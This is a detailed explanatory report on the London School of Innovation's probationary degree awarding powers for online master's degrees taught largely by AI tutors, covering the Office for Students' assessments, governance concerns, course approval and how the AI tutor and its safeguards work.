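# The London School of Innovation's AI-taught master's degrees

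## What the regulator approved in March 2026

In March 2026 the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, gave the London School of Innovation (LSI) the power to award its own degrees for four years, on probation. LSI is an independent postgraduate school in Sutton, south-west London, that intends to teach master's degrees online and largely through AI. Its AI tutor works with one student at a time, explaining the material, asking questions and commenting on practice work. Students can read the material or have an AI avatar present it, according to Times Higher Education's *Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses* (2026). Academics mark the work that counts towards the degree. The OfS's assessors judged plans, policies and a demonstration of the software because LSI had no students enrolled at the time.

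### A school that grew out of a software company

LSI began in 2013 as Geeks Academy, a venture to train more people for digital work. Its founders are Somayeh Aghnia, now LSI's chair, and Paymon Khamooshi, its president. According to the Office for Students' *Degree awarding powers assessment report for London School of Innovation* (2026), they also own Geeks Ltd, a software company that had taught its own staff courses in artificial intelligence. They created the school as a separate entity because those courses succeeded. London School of Innovation's *About LSI* also credits them with WordUp, a language-learning app.

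LSI and Geeks remain close, although their only legal links are the founders' seats on LSI's board of directors and a set of contracts. Geeks licenses proprietary systems to LSI and seconds some staff to it. Geeks has also done part of the technical work on the Automated Governance System (AGS), the software that LSI uses for teaching, student records, course approval and committee business. LSI plans to maintain the AGS itself and pay Geeks for further development, so an approver with questions about the platform may need answers from both companies.

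Khamooshi (2026) writes in *More, not less* that the founders financed the school with money from their careers and earlier ventures, without an investment firm, and that its articles of association commit it to reinvesting all revenue. By June 2026, LSI was also looking for outside money, inviting "capital partnerships" in *Strategic Partnerships* to support its next stage.

LSI told the OfS that it would teach six Master of Science (MSc) courses during probation:

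- Data Science and Analytics
- Digital Innovation and Entrepreneurship
- AI and Machine Learning
- Software Technical Leadership
- Digital Project Management
- AI for Business Transformation

The school has also run short professional and executive courses since 2024. Several, including GenAI Agent Engineering and Digital Entrepreneurship, share a title with a master's module, so people may already have studied some of the degree material. The OfS did not count these courses as higher education.

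### Levels, credits and four kinds of permission

English qualifications have levels that indicate their difficulty. A bachelor's degree is Level 6, a master's degree Level 7 and a doctorate Level 8. Credits measure the size of a qualification, and one credit stands for ten notional hours, the time a typical student should need for everything from reading to assessment. London School of Innovation's *Programme Specification (Flexible Online)* lists the MSc AI for Business Transformation at 180 credits, or 1,800 hours. A student who leaves early can receive a postgraduate certificate after earning 60 credits or a postgraduate diploma after 120.

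Full-time students take 60 credits in each of three four-month semesters, which averages about 35 hours of work a week over the year. Part-time students do half the weekly hours for twice as long. In this MSc, 150 credits are compulsory, including a final project worth 60, and students choose the other 30. The credit total does not separate hours with an academic from hours with the AI tutor, so two 180-credit degrees can differ greatly in how much human teaching they contain.

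A school that wants to offer such a degree in England deals with several permissions. One is registration, which puts a provider on the official list of the Office for Students (OfS) after checks that include quality and standards. LSI is registered, and the OfS's *Assessment for quality and standards initial conditions B7 and B8* (2025) is the expert assessment of its quality and standards for that purpose. Registration gives eligible students access to government loans, but it does not allow a school to award degrees.

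To offer degrees, the school needs either degree awarding powers (DAPs), which legally permit it to award degrees in its own name, or a partner that has them. In a partnership, known as validation, a university approves the school's course and awards the degree itself. LSI has no such partner. Its programme specification names LSI as both the teaching institution and the awarding body, so no outside university vouches for the standard of the degree. People who usually judge a small private college by its partner university have to judge LSI directly.

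A provider needs a further permission, called university title, to use the word "university" in its name. LSI does not appear to hold it. The OfS's entries on the March decision cover the power to award degrees but don't mention university title, and LSI describes itself in its list of core facts as a "UK higher education institution". Khamooshi's phrase "AI-native university" describes a way of working and has no legal standing.

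### The terms of the grant

The legal instrument is the two-page Statutory Instrument 273 of 2026, which The Stationery Office sells as *The Power to Award Degrees etc. (London School of Innovation Ltd) Order* (2026). The regulator, the Office for Students, summarises its effect in *Degree awarding powers* and its probationary status in *DAPs assessment reports*.

| Term | What the OfS granted to LSI |
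|---|---|
| Type | New degree awarding powers (New DAPs), on probation |
| Awards | Taught awards up to and including Level 7 |
| Subjects | Computing; engineering and technology; business and management; combined and general studies |
| Start | 13 March 2026 |
| End | 12 March 2030 |

New DAPs are the version of the powers for providers with less than three years of higher education delivery. The OfS normally grants them for three years, but LSI has them for four. The OfS gives no reason in its summary, but it may have been the same as for another new provider, the New Model Institute for Technology and Engineering, whose powers it extended to allow time for a full three-year probation and the assessment work that follows.

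The grant covers subjects rather than individual courses. When the OfS renewed the College of Legal Practice's powers in 2025, it listed the specific awards, such as a Master of Law in legal practice. LSI's order has no such list, and the level it states is a maximum. The OfS explains in its entry for the Engineering College of Technology that taught awards up to Level 7 include foundation and bachelor's degrees. LSI's powers are wider than the plans the assessors examined. It plans accelerated undergraduate courses for October 2027, well within the probation period, but the assessment report lists only MSc and MBA courses, whether for teaching during probation or for development towards full powers. The assessors' favourable view of the six MSc courses is not evidence about the quality of an undergraduate degree.

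The present order expires in March 2030. A full-time student who starts in 2027 should finish well before then, but London School of Innovation's *Online degrees* lists a maximum of five years for flexible online study. A student who took the full five years would finish after the order expires.

LSI does not always mention these limits. Its list of core facts, which includes guidance for AI search assistants on how to describe the school, gives the month of the grant but not the probation or the end date. Anyone who relies on a chatbot's summary of LSI may want to read the OfS's entry too.

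### Did the regulator approve degrees taught by AI?

The OfS's decision does not separately approve AI teaching. The regulator's entry for LSI lists a level, a set of subjects and dates, as do its entries for a performing arts institute and an engineering college. The order would read the same if LSI taught by lecture. The assessment has no criterion for AI either. Every applicant for New DAPs is assessed on academic governance, regulatory frameworks, academic standards, the quality of the academic experience, staff, support for students and evaluation of performance.

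The OfS considered the AI when it made its decision. It had a report from the assessors, who had seen LSI's learning platform at work and found LSI's plans credible. The OfS could have refused if it thought AI tutors were incompatible with a master's degree, so the grant is good evidence that it sees no such incompatibility in principle. The grant is much weaker evidence about whether students learn well this way, because there were no students to observe.

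*Masters students to be taught with AI in UK*, an article on the Australian higher education news site Future Campus, calls LSI the first institution in the UK, and possibly the world, with a national regulator's approval "to teach degrees using AI tutors". This overstates the order because it suggests that the regulator licensed a teaching method. Times Higher Education's headline, about powers for a new provider with AI-taught courses, is more accurate.

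The claim that LSI was the first had circulated since March. *LSI wins degree-awarding powers for AI-led teaching* (Lagonsin, 2026) called LSI the first "AI-native university" in the UK to receive the powers, and Durham University's *First UK “AI native” HEI granted degree awarding powers* repeated the claim on a web page about generative AI. Neither Lagonsin nor Future Campus cites a comparison with other providers, and the OfS's summaries of the decision do not call LSI the first. The OfS regulates only England, so it could not certify a first for the whole UK.

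LSI set out its own case on 7 May in *Which Is the World's First AI-Native University?* (2026). It defines an AI-native institution as one that builds AI into the core of its teaching, redistributes academics' work accordingly, keeps assessment under human control and deliberately designs the social side of study. LSI considers four rivals. It rules out Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, because it teaches AI as a subject through ordinary lectures and labs, and India's Universal AI University because it relies on a residential campus. POSTECH, in South Korea, announced an "AI-Native University" programme in July 2025 but is still in transition.

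LSI's claim to be first is hardest to defend against Maestro University in the United States, which makes the same claim and also uses AI tutors. LSI says Maestro's owners bought an already accredited institution and introduced AI-led teaching in 2025, apparently without new outside scrutiny, whereas LSI had submitted its own model to the OfS in 2022. But this compares LSI's application date with Maestro's launch date. Maestro probably had degree students first, because LSI had none in 2025. LSI also wrote the definition used in the comparison and chose which rivals to include.

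LSI may well have been the first school to obtain English degree awarding powers with AI tutors at the centre of its plans, but the OfS's orders cannot confirm or rule this out because they do not record teaching methods. LSI was not the first new school to obtain powers before opening. BUILA's *UK* (2020), a news item from an association of British universities' international staff, reports that the OfS gave them to the London Interdisciplinary School in 2020, while it was still recruiting its first students for 2021. That school has since completed its probation and gained full powers.

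### The moving launch date

LSI first planned to open in October 2025, but the OfS's assessors did not finish their work until 27 November. After the grant, the planned opening date became June 2026. LSI gave that date to Times Higher Education in April and still included it in its list of core facts in August. Future Campus expected the first enrolments to be modest.

What happened in June is unclear. That month LSI's partnerships page still described "accelerating the launch" of the master's courses as work in progress. In late October its *MSc AI for Business Transformation* page gave an application deadline of 23 November 2026, and by early December its *MSc in Artificial Intelligence* page listed a February 2027 start for both of the school's AI master's degrees. LSI has not said whether this is the first intake or a later one. It could be a later one, since LSI's *FAQs* describes semesters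 that begin around the start of February, June and October.

As of 5 December 2026, neither LSI nor the OfS had published the number of master's students, confirmed that anyone started in June, or released results from a first module. A few students may still have started without a public launch, because in April LSI was telling flexible online students that they could register at any time of year.

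London School of Innovation's home page carries student comments, which it presents as first-hand experience, praising the quizzes, the examples and the ease of the platform. The comments are unsigned and undated, and none names a degree or module, so they could come from people on the short courses rather than the degrees.

The course's start date can help anyone verifying an LSI certificate. A full-time MSc takes twelve months, so if a group did begin in June 2026, the first master's degrees are due around the middle of 2027. If the first group actually starts in February 2027, they are due in early 2028. A postgraduate certificate could come sooner, because a full-time student can earn 60 credits in one semester.

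## How a new school gets permission to award degrees

LSI applied for its own degree awarding powers instead of asking a university to validate its courses. It had to pass two assessments, one for registration and one called the New DAPs test.

### Validation or independent powers

A validating university vouches for a small school's standards and does much of its administrative work. The Office for Students advises schools that plan to operate without one to check whether they can ratify awards, issue transcripts and certificates, run a student record system and provide services such as a library themselves. The university also lends the school its reputation, since employers who have never heard of the school probably know the university. The university's academics also have enough experience marking master's projects to recognise weak ones.

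The academic board of a school with its own degree-awarding powers can approve a course or replace an outdated module without waiting for a partner university, which is useful in a subject that changes as quickly as AI. The school also doesn't have to persuade a university to put its name to an unusual way of teaching. But it has to build everything the partner would have supplied. According to the Office for Students, a school on probation also normally cannot let other providers offer its courses through validation or subcontracting. The regulator also says probation usually lasts three or four years, so LSI's four-year term is within the normal range.

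In April 2024, LSI told assessors that it intended to apply for degree-awarding powers once its registration was complete. It was already building the AGS, which will supply transcripts, and it later subscribed to two digital library services.

### Registration

The OfS registers a new school only if it meets a set of initial conditions, two of which concern its courses. Under condition B7, which covers quality, the school needs credible plans for a good academic experience, sufficient resources and support, and reliable assessment. Under condition B8, its courses must meet the national standards for the level of the degree.

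Two academics and a member of the regulator's staff assessed LSI for the Office for Students between 7 December 2023 and 23 April 2024. They read its policies and course documents, asked for more evidence in March and spent the last two days of the assessment at the school, where they met managers and governors and tried the learning platform. At the time, LSI planned to offer four MSc courses, and there was no student work to examine.

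The assessors checked the standards largely by comparing documents. The credit totals matched the national figure for a master's degree, and the course aims matched the national description of what a graduate at that level can do. The assessors noticed that the course documents didn't directly show how individual modules led to the degree's overall outcomes. By the second assessment, LSI had a document mapping the modules to those outcomes.

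The assessors had more doubts about quality, mostly because the courses were unfinished. The table shows what became of several of these doubts in the New DAPs test, whose assessors visited about fifteen months later.

| Doubt in April 2024 | LSI's reply | Position at the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Course materials on the platform were incomplete | The courses were still in development, and LSI would revise them after comments from outside academics and practitioners | LSI had full specifications for six courses, but the platform was still unfinished |
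| Modules had too many learning outcomes for their size | LSI was reviewing the number, which its own academic advisers had also questioned | An example module, Applied Machine Learning, had five outcomes, which the assessors found appropriate |
| Course specifications gave no entry requirements | Technical courses would require a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree, and applicants to the others could take a preparatory course | Specifications included entry requirements |
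| The core modules of the MSc Software Technical Leadership contained little about leadership | LSI would add it | The assessors did not discuss it |
| LSI had not decided what library resources to buy | It was exploring partnerships with Senate House and King's College libraries | It had two digital library subscriptions |
| There were no sample assessments | The assessors record no reply and relied on course documents and regulations | Sample briefs and papers were ready, but no student had taken an assessment |

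The assessors also asked whether LSI's use of an AI tool to generate course content was ethical and whether it contradicted the school's own AI policy. LSI's co-founder replied that the Director of Education, the school's senior academic manager, had years of experience in legal practice and could ensure that the content complied with the law and met expected standards of academic integrity. LSI added that it disclosed its use of AI on its website and was working with a behavioural psychologist on students' anxieties about the technology.

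This was a partial answer, because a lawyer may spot a copyright problem or a missing attribution, but legal experience is little help in checking whether a generated explanation of deep learning is correct. LSI had a better answer in 2025, when it demonstrated course design software that sends drafts to a module leader, a programme leader, an industry adviser, an external academic and the Academic Board. It also planned to employ part-time academics to help review AI-generated content. The process looks sound, although LSI did not yet have all the teaching staff needed to run it.

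The assessors also worried that students who learned from AI-generated material would assume they could submit it too. LSI replied that its AI policy applied to staff and students, and it would train students to avoid misconduct. The assessors found the platform "very text heavy" and asked whether students would have enough contact with teachers. LSI promised more visual material and access to a human tutor alongside every AI tool.

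The assessors concluded that LSI had credible plans for quality and that its standards were appropriate. Most of the replies they accepted were promises, which was enough because the condition concerns plans. LSI kept several of those promises before the second assessment, which is a modest point in its favour. The OfS published the registration report on 8 May 2025, more than a year after the visit, so the report's description of LSI was already old.

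### The New DAPs test

After an initial check that LSI was eligible and suitable, the OfS appointed three academic experts and a member of its own staff to carry out the test. Professor Marc Griffith led the team. The Office for Students gives these dates for the assessment and publication of the report:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | The OfS appoints the assessors |
| 21 March 2025 | LSI submits its New DAPs plan, a self-assessment and supporting documents |
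| 30 May and 16 June 2025 | LSI answers two requests for more information |
| 9 July 2025 | The assessors visit the Sutton campus |
| 11 July 2025 | They hold a second visit online |
| 21 July 2025 | LSI sends further evidence requested after the visits |
| 27 November 2025 | The assessment ends |
| 2 April 2026 | The OfS publishes the assessors' report |

The OfS paused work on applications for registration and degree awarding powers from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *OfS support & guidance*, a web page from the membership body Independent Higher Education. LSI's assessment still went ahead during those months, perhaps because its application was already under way.

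Applying may also take less work now. Since August 2025, *Regulatory advice 12* (2018), the Office for Students' guide for applicants, has offered a choice between the original evidence requirements and a streamlined version. The Office for Students made the change to clarify the requirements and remove duplication. LSI had submitted its evidence five months before the change.

The assessors had to decide whether LSI had a credible New DAPs plan, whether it fully understood the criteria, and whether it had set the standards of its courses at the right level. A New DAPs plan sets out, with dates, how a school will meet every criterion by the end of probation. The assessors considered the plan and LSI's understanding separately for each of the seven criteria.

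| Criterion | What the school has to show | What the assessors wanted added to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Academic governance | Clear responsibility for academic decisions, a role for students in them, and careful control of any partnerships | Recruitment of academic leaders, committee meetings and student members |
| B1: Regulatory frameworks | Complete rules for awarding credit and degrees, and a definitive record of every course | Internal audits, staffing and arrangements for transcripts |
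| B2: Academic standards | Degrees at the right level and comparable with those of other UK institutions | Dates for monitoring and review |
| B3: Quality of the academic experience | Good courses, teaching and assessment for all students, wherever and however they study | Dates for monitoring and review |
| C1: Academic and professional staff | Enough qualified staff, with support to keep their knowledge and teaching up to date | Recruitment and staff development |
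| D1: Support for students | Resources that help students develop academically, personally and professionally | Careers activities, resources, surveys and reviews |
| E1: Evaluation of performance | An effective way to find and correct the school's own weaknesses | Nothing |

LSI met all seven criteria on both counts, and the assessors found the standards of its courses appropriate. For six of the criteria, they asked LSI to change its New DAPs plan before probation began. Most of the commitments involved were already in other LSI documents, such as its workforce plan and monitoring regulations, but the assessors wanted the main dates and actions in the New DAPs plan because the OfS uses it to monitor the school.

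The assessors also wanted the plan to address the risk of relying too heavily on AI, which they say in the body of their report but leave out of the summary of changes. Someone approving a course should read the full discussion of the relevant criterion as well as the table of results.

### What "met" means without students

The assessors marked a criterion as "met" when they thought LSI understood it and could reasonably be expected to satisfy it in full by the end of probation. The overall standard for New DAPs similarly requires the school to be an "emerging" academic community whose quality systems are effective "in prospect". A school that applies for full powers, by contrast, has a teaching record that assessors can examine.

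The assessors did have some evidence of LSI at work. Its Academic Board had existed since September 2024. External academics had commented on the draft regulations in January 2025, and the minutes showed the board discussing their comments and agreeing changes. The board had also followed LSI's own rules when appointing external examiners. These records are useful evidence that a small group of people could run a committee properly, but they provide no evidence about teaching.

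LSI met criterion D1, which covers support for students, with some problems still unresolved. Every LSI module has a compulsory exam, and the school's policy gave students who need support 20 per cent extra time. The assessors said one fixed allowance might not suit everyone's needs, called this a potential weakness and told LSI to review it. LSI had also not yet hired a Director of Student Services. It still met the criterion because the rest of the plan was convincing. For example, students would have a personal academic tutor before induction and meet that tutor at least three times a year.

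The assessors also noticed that LSI's student engagement policy named a national survey for research students instead of the one for taught students. Reading documents is a good way to catch such mistakes, but it can't show whether a tutor will notice that a student has stopped logging in.

Criterion E1, which covers how a school evaluates its own performance, was the only one for which the assessors wanted no changes to LSI's plan. Module leaders will review marks, student surveys and external examiners' comments, and programme leaders will combine their findings in an annual review for the Director of Education. The AGS will give each resulting action an owner and a deadline. LSI also set itself targets, including graduating at least 80 per cent of students on time and responding to 90 per cent of survey feedback within a month.

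But the clean result is mainly evidence of a well-designed process, because LSI had never taught a module and so had little performance to evaluate. The closest thing to a practical test came during course approval, when an outside academic told LSI that the entry criteria for the MSc Digital Innovation and Entrepreneurship were too restrictive. LSI changed them to admit humanities graduates and to clarify how it would treat work experience.

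The assessors were open about these limits. They could not confirm, or had no evidence to judge:

- whether LSI would apply its academic regulations fully and consistently
- whether teaching staff would base their courses and assessments on the official course records
- whether the AGS would keep those records reliably, because LSI did not expect to finish the system until the end of 2025
- whether LSI would approve courses consistently, since its Academic Board had held only one round of approvals
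- whether the marking criteria for real assessments would match national standards
- how complaints, appeals and misconduct cases would work in practice
- what students would think of online and hybrid study, and whether LSI's learning spaces would be respectful
- how well support staff would work with the people who design courses, because LSI had yet to recruit key support staff
- how the Academic Board would respond to external examiners' reports

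These gaps cover most of what a student would notice about a degree. They are easy to miss because some of the assessors' conclusions use the present tense. In the discussion of academic standards, for example, the assessors say that LSI's arrangements for approving and reviewing courses are "applied consistently", although a few paragraphs earlier they say that it was too soon to tell. A favourable conclusion can therefore mislead if it is quoted without the reasoning above it.

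The timetable they assessed is out of date as well. Year One of LSI's plan ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 and included the start of teaching. LSI's degree-awarding powers began only in March 2026, when Year One was almost over. The sequence of steps may still be sound, but an approver needs the current dates from LSI.

### Overlapping roles

The assessors' main concern about governance was that a few people held too many positions. LSI's formal structure separates responsibilities clearly. The Board of Directors has delegated strategic decisions to a Board of Governors. The Board of Governors appoints the president to run the school and has made the Academic Board responsible for academic standards. In practice, both directors also sat on the Board of Governors and the Executive Committee, which manages the school's services and budgets. The president chaired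 the Executive Committee, was also Director of Technology, and sat on the Board of Governors, which was supposed to hold the president to account.

Neither the president nor the chair of governors had held a governance role in a UK higher education institution, although both had extensive industry experience. Some governors had led faculties or worked in education elsewhere. Academic leadership depended heavily on the Director of Education, who chaired the Academic Board and was covering committee roles intended for programme leaders. The director would also chair the examination boards that confirm marks and degrees, and would receive all reports on modules and courses. The assessors warned that this reliance on one person could become a single point of failure as the school grew.

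The assessors also questioned a rule on academic appeals, which are challenges to the decisions of examination boards. The president could overturn the chair's refusal to change a decision if the refusal was "manifestly unreasonable". This could let a founder make the final decision on an academic result, and the assessors asked when the president would use the power. LSI offered to review and clarify its rules. Appeals against misconduct findings followed a different procedure, set out in a separate document, which the assessors thought might confuse people.

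The assessors accepted the overlaps as normal for a small school that had not opened. LSI planned to recruit programme leaders, put up to three students on the Board of Governors and add a student to the Academic Board. This remedy is reasonable but depends on recruitment, and the assessors thought the staffing plans might be too ambitious. Hiring programme leaders would also not be enough to make the governors more independent of the founders. An approver should therefore ask who sits on each board now, and which members have no other job at LSI or Geeks.

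### Who approved the courses?

LSI has so few staff that the people who designed its courses could have ended up approving them. Approving a course takes three decisions. The Board of Governors considers whether the course fits the school's strategy, the Executive Committee considers whether the school can deliver it, and the Academic Board decides whether it meets academic standards. Academics from other institutions review the course before the final decision.

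LSI dealt with the conflict of interest by leaving the final decision to the Academic Board's two external academics, who approved the courses unanimously. The assessors were satisfied that this reduced the risk. It was a sensible safeguard, although two external members of the board had also advised on the academic regulations and so already knew something of the school's plans. LSI intends to include internal members in future decisions, so new courses may have less independent approval than the first ones did, unless the external members keep enough votes to block a weak proposal.

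The evidence for this safeguard covers only four of the six courses. The assessors reviewed the full development and approval documents for those four. They say LSI had approved specifications for all six, but they don't describe the same external decision for the MSc AI and Machine Learning or the MSc Software Technical Leadership. Someone considering either course should ask LSI for the approval record, especially for Software Technical Leadership, given the earlier doubts about its content.

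Academics from four institutions contributed to the reviews, and LSI answered their suggestions point by point. One asked whether the data science course should include generative AI and Spark, a widely used tool for processing large datasets. LSI replied that two existing modules covered these topics without naming them. LSI did consider the criticism, but judging whether the topics receive enough attention would require seeing the teaching materials.

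The industry advice was less independent. All the credited industry advisers came from one organisation with close ties to LSI. The assessors did not name the organisation. LSI said it had chosen the advisers for their expertise and promised a wider range next time. The assessors accepted this but warned that using one organisation could look like a conflict of interest and narrow the advice. LSI had no students at the time, so none took part in the approvals.

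The assessors also suggested improvements to later reviews. LSI had compared its courses with standards from the British Computer Society and the Chartered Management Institute, but not with those of several international computing bodies mentioned in the national guidelines for computing degrees. It also planned to reapprove each course every six years, which the assessors thought might be too infrequent for computing. The first full reapproval would come after LSI's current degree-awarding powers expire. LSI also plans annual reviews, which will have to catch outdated material in the meantime.

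### The final decision

The assessors draft a report to advise the Office for Students (OfS). The OfS reviews it internally, shares it with the school and sends it to its Quality Assessment Committee, which gives separate advice on quality and standards. The OfS then decides whether to grant degree-awarding powers. In LSI's case, it also considered whether the school was suitable to hold them, focusing on its compliance with the conditions of registration.

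About fifteen weeks passed between the end of the assessment and the start of LSI's degree-awarding powers. When the Office for Students published the assessors' report in April 2026, it removed some details to protect the identity of individual staff. Two of the cuts are in the discussion of the first five teachers' CVs and expertise, so an approver who wants to know who will teach a course has to ask LSI.

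## How the AI teaching works

Staff and AI software draft an LSI module together, a series of reviewers approve it, and the AI tutor then explains it differently to each student. Assessors from the Office for Students saw much of this software working in July 2025, but no master's student had used it by then.

### Drafting and approving a module

Khamooshi told Future Campus that people work with AI at every stage of writing the curriculum, using prompt templates, which are reusable instructions for a language model with gaps for the details. A quiz template might always include instructions to write ten master's-level questions and explain each wrong answer, with gaps for the topic and the skill to test. Templates make drafts more consistent, and a school can write its own quality rules into them.

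LSI had built such rules into the design software it showed the assessors. The software automates part of the drafting, then sends the draft to a chain of reviewers, which the assessors thought would protect academic standards.

Each reviewer can catch different problems. The module leader knows the subject, and the programme leader can see how the module fits the rest of the degree. Industry reviewers judge whether the skills are useful at work. At a round table in January 2025, LSI asked them whether its modules matched their industry's needs and whether they missed any emerging trends. LSI then said it would consider adding budget management to its Modern Requirements Engineering module. The external academic can compare the standard with that at other universities, and the Academic Board makes the final academic decision.

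The Office for Students assessors call the external academic reviewer an "academic external examiner", but LSI's rules bar external examiners from advising on the design of a course they examine. The assessors may have used the term loosely. If they didn't, the same person could help to approve a module and later check its marks.

The assessors looked closely at a module called Applied Machine Learning. One of its five learning outcomes is that students can "develop machine learning models using industry-standard tools". LSI classes this as a technical skill and links it to an assessment in which students develop a complex problem, analyse it and reflect on their work. Reviewers can use this link to check whether the assessment tests the outcome. Every module follows one of five patterns, which LSI calls research, professional, technical, foundational and seminar teaching systems. The pattern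 affects the balance between exam and coursework.

Such a specification is short enough for a committee to read. The teaching material is much longer, and someone who knows the subject has to check it line by line. LSI planned to hire part-time academics to do this and to support the first online students. A mistake they miss could affect more than one degree, because some core modules are shared. AI in Business, for example, is part of both the AI and Machine Learning and the Digital Innovation and Entrepreneurship courses.

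AGS, the software LSI uses to run its teaching and its committees, stores each approved specification with a history of comments and changes. Anyone approving a degree can ask to see that history for one technical module. It should show whether reviewers corrected the AI-written content or only commented on the outline.

### How the tutor adapts a module

LSI gives each student an AI tutor when they join. According to Khamooshi, LSI briefs the tutor on the student's professional background, learning preferences and goals, and the tutor works within a syllabus that academic staff have designed and approved. Students on the same module share this syllabus, but each student's tutor adapts how it explains the material.

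Khamooshi also mentioned "dynamic context injection" to Future Campus as part of the engineering behind the tutor. The phrase generally means that software adds relevant information to a language model's instructions each time it needs a response. Suppose that a student who manages hospital appointments is taking Applied Machine Learning and asks what overfitting is. (A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones.) A typical system would handle the question like this:

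1. The software identifies the student and the part of the module that the student has reached.
2. It retrieves the student's profile, which might include the hospital job, a preference for short explanations and a recent mistake about test data.
3. It retrieves the approved module material on overfitting.
4. It combines the profile and the material with the student's question and some standing rules, such as "stay within the syllabus" or "finish with a question".
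5. The language model receives all of this as one long input and writes a reply, perhaps using missed appointments as its example.
6. The software records the exchange and uses the updated record when it prepares the next input.

The underlying model doesn't need retraining for each student. In a system of this kind, the software stores a student's background in a database and supplies it to the model whenever it is needed, although LSI says in its publicity that the tutor "learns" it. The quality of a reply therefore depends on the student's profile and the choice of material as well as on the model.

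LSI also uses what it calls an Interactive Knowledge Graph, a map of the concepts in a module and the links between them. A student has to understand training data and test data before overfitting makes sense, so the map would link those concepts. The tutor records which concepts the student has mastered and can return to one the student got wrong earlier. Students and staff can follow progress on a dashboard with red, amber and green ratings. LSI plans for the system to alert the student success team and the student's personal tutor when engagement falls.

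### Mistakes and missing details

The reviewers who approve a module can check its source material, but not every explanation the tutor will write. Giving the tutor approved material makes it less likely to invent an answer, but it can still misinterpret the material or choose an example from the student's job that doesn't fit the concept.

Khamooshi acknowledges that AI tutors can be "confidently incorrect" and describes three safeguards. The AI gives feedback only on formative work, which doesn't count towards the degree. Students can ask an academic to review any AI feedback. LSI audits the tutor's output under the supervision of its Academic Board.

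The right to a review is most useful to students who suspect an error. A beginner who receives a fluent but false explanation of overfitting may have no reason to doubt it, and may then rely on it to answer several practice questions. The audits therefore matter more than the right to a review, but Khamooshi doesn't say how many responses LSI checks, who checks them or what they have found.

LSI has not disclosed which language model the tutor uses or how often the tutor makes mistakes. A useful error rate would be reported separately for each subject, because a model that explains project management well may be less reliable on the mathematics of deep learning. It would also need to be compared with the error rate of human teachers.

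The model may also change. LSI told the assessors that it would integrate the latest AI technologies into its platform, partly so that students would not need to pay for them. This is sensible, but the tutor in use in 2027 may behave differently from the one the assessors saw in 2025. LSI should be able to say which tests it repeats before it replaces a model, and whether an academic sees the results.

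### From the first chapter to the closing dialogue

Each module has ten chapters in text and video, with the AI avatar as an optional presenter, and LSI has since added audio. *Executive Education*, an LSI web page from October 2026, invites students to study on a commute, during a workout or "at 2am before a deadline". The platform the assessors saw also contained some prerecorded lectures.

The lessons loosely follow a sequence that the Office for Students assessors recorded as "context, scenario, challenge, answer". In a lesson on overfitting, the context might be a hospital that wants to predict missed appointments, and the scenario might be a model that worked well on last year's records but failed this year. The challenge would be to work out why, and the answer would come after the student had tried. The assessors regarded this as active learning because students have to use an idea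 soon after they learn it.

Students can also discuss the subject with an avatar that plays another student. The assessors saw this "virtual peer" ask and answer questions in the demonstration. It gives online students some practice at talking through ideas, but it can't draw on experience from a real job, as a fellow professional could.

Each week, students complete formative quizzes and what LSI calls Socratic self-reflections, and the AI gives feedback almost instantly. Socratic teaching uses questions to make students examine their own reasoning. Paresh Kathrani, LSI's director of education, told Times Higher Education that each module also ends with a "Socratic dialogue", in which the student answers the AI tutor's questions about the content and reflects on it. Since LSI limits the AI to formative feedback, this conversation should not affect the degree result.

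LSI also advertises role-play exercises. A student might lead a tense project review, negotiate a technical compromise or find the cause of a system failure under time pressure, then repeat the exercise with a different approach. In its fact sheet, LSI says it uses role-play for "applied learning and assessment", but this wording doesn't make clear whether any of these exercises count towards the degree.

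The table separates what the assessors saw from what LSI has said since.

| Part of the teaching | Evidence in the 2025 assessment | LSI's later description |
|---|---|---|
| Modules on the platform | Demonstration of several modules; LSI expected to finish the platform by the end of 2025 | The platform supports its short courses as well as its degrees |
| AI tutor | Screenshot of the tutor explaining concepts | A private tutor for every student, available at all hours |
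| Virtual peer | Seen in the demonstration | Its recent web pages describe role-play instead |
| Feedback on practice work | Screenshot of AI feedback on weekly assignments | Instant AI feedback, with more from academics on request |
| Role-play | Not described by the assessors | Advertised for degrees and executive courses |
| Socratic questioning | Planned as part of weekly formative work | A dialogue at the end of each module |
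| Mobile app | Planned for autumn 2025 | Study by phone advertised in October 2026 |

LSI has not published data on how master's students use any of these features. Its executive education page, like its home page, has unsigned student comments, but none of them mentions an AI tutor or an avatar.

LSI has also given different impressions of how much practice work a human reads. On its master's page in April 2026, it said that students would get AI feedback "while you wait for teachers' review", which suggests that a teacher reviews everything. Elsewhere on the page, and again in October, it said that students could request feedback from academics, which could mean that a student who never asks gets only AI feedback.

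### Flipped learning and human contact

LSI calls its approach flipped learning. In flipped learning, students study new material by themselves and use their time with teachers and classmates to discuss and apply it. In a traditional course, students often hear new material in a lecture and apply it later on their own.

Khamooshi describes how this might work for a student with a full-time job. On Tuesday evening the student studies a new concept with the AI tutor, and on Wednesday completes an exercise and gets immediate feedback. On Thursday the student joins the module leader and other students in a live seminar spent entirely on debate, case work and applying the material. On Friday the student discusses a dissertation idea with a personal academic tutor.

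The first online students may not have a week like this. Two days before Khamooshi's essay appeared, Times Higher Education reported that Kathrani had said "live lecturers" and blended learning would arrive in LSI's second year. The documents LSI gave the Office for Students assessors also reserve seminars and workshops for hybrid students, who will study partly on campus. Online students would do individual assignments with AI avatars in place of classmates.

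LSI may have added live online seminars to its plans after the assessment, or Khamooshi may have been describing the later, blended version. The difference is important because discussion is the second half of flipped learning. Without the Thursday seminar, an online student would do both halves mainly with software. Applicants should ask for a timetable for their own mode of study that shows the live sessions.

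Kathrani describes three layers of human support: module leaders, who oversee the content; a student success team, which looks after students' wellbeing; and personal tutors. Students can request a one-to-one meeting with their module leader at any time, but according to the assessors, human tutors are available during UK office hours, in scheduled sessions or by email. If those hours are nine to five, they run from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. in California.

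The amount of contact is also uncertain. The only guaranteed contact mentioned in the assessment is three meetings a year with a personal tutor, far fewer than Khamooshi's example of a Friday meeting might suggest. Neither Khamooshi nor Kathrani gives a minimum number of hours with a module leader.

LSI's IT team also answers ordinary requests only during office hours, from 9am to 5pm, although LSI told the assessors that it would respond to critical faults at any hour. A platform fault could be more disruptive at LSI than on a conventional course, because students could lose access to the AI teaching as well as the reading list.

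### The hours in a 15-credit module

At ten notional hours per credit, a 15-credit module represents 150 hours. LSI's platform estimates the time for each activity, and in the 15-credit example that the Office for Students assessors looked at, the estimates added up to 81 hours.

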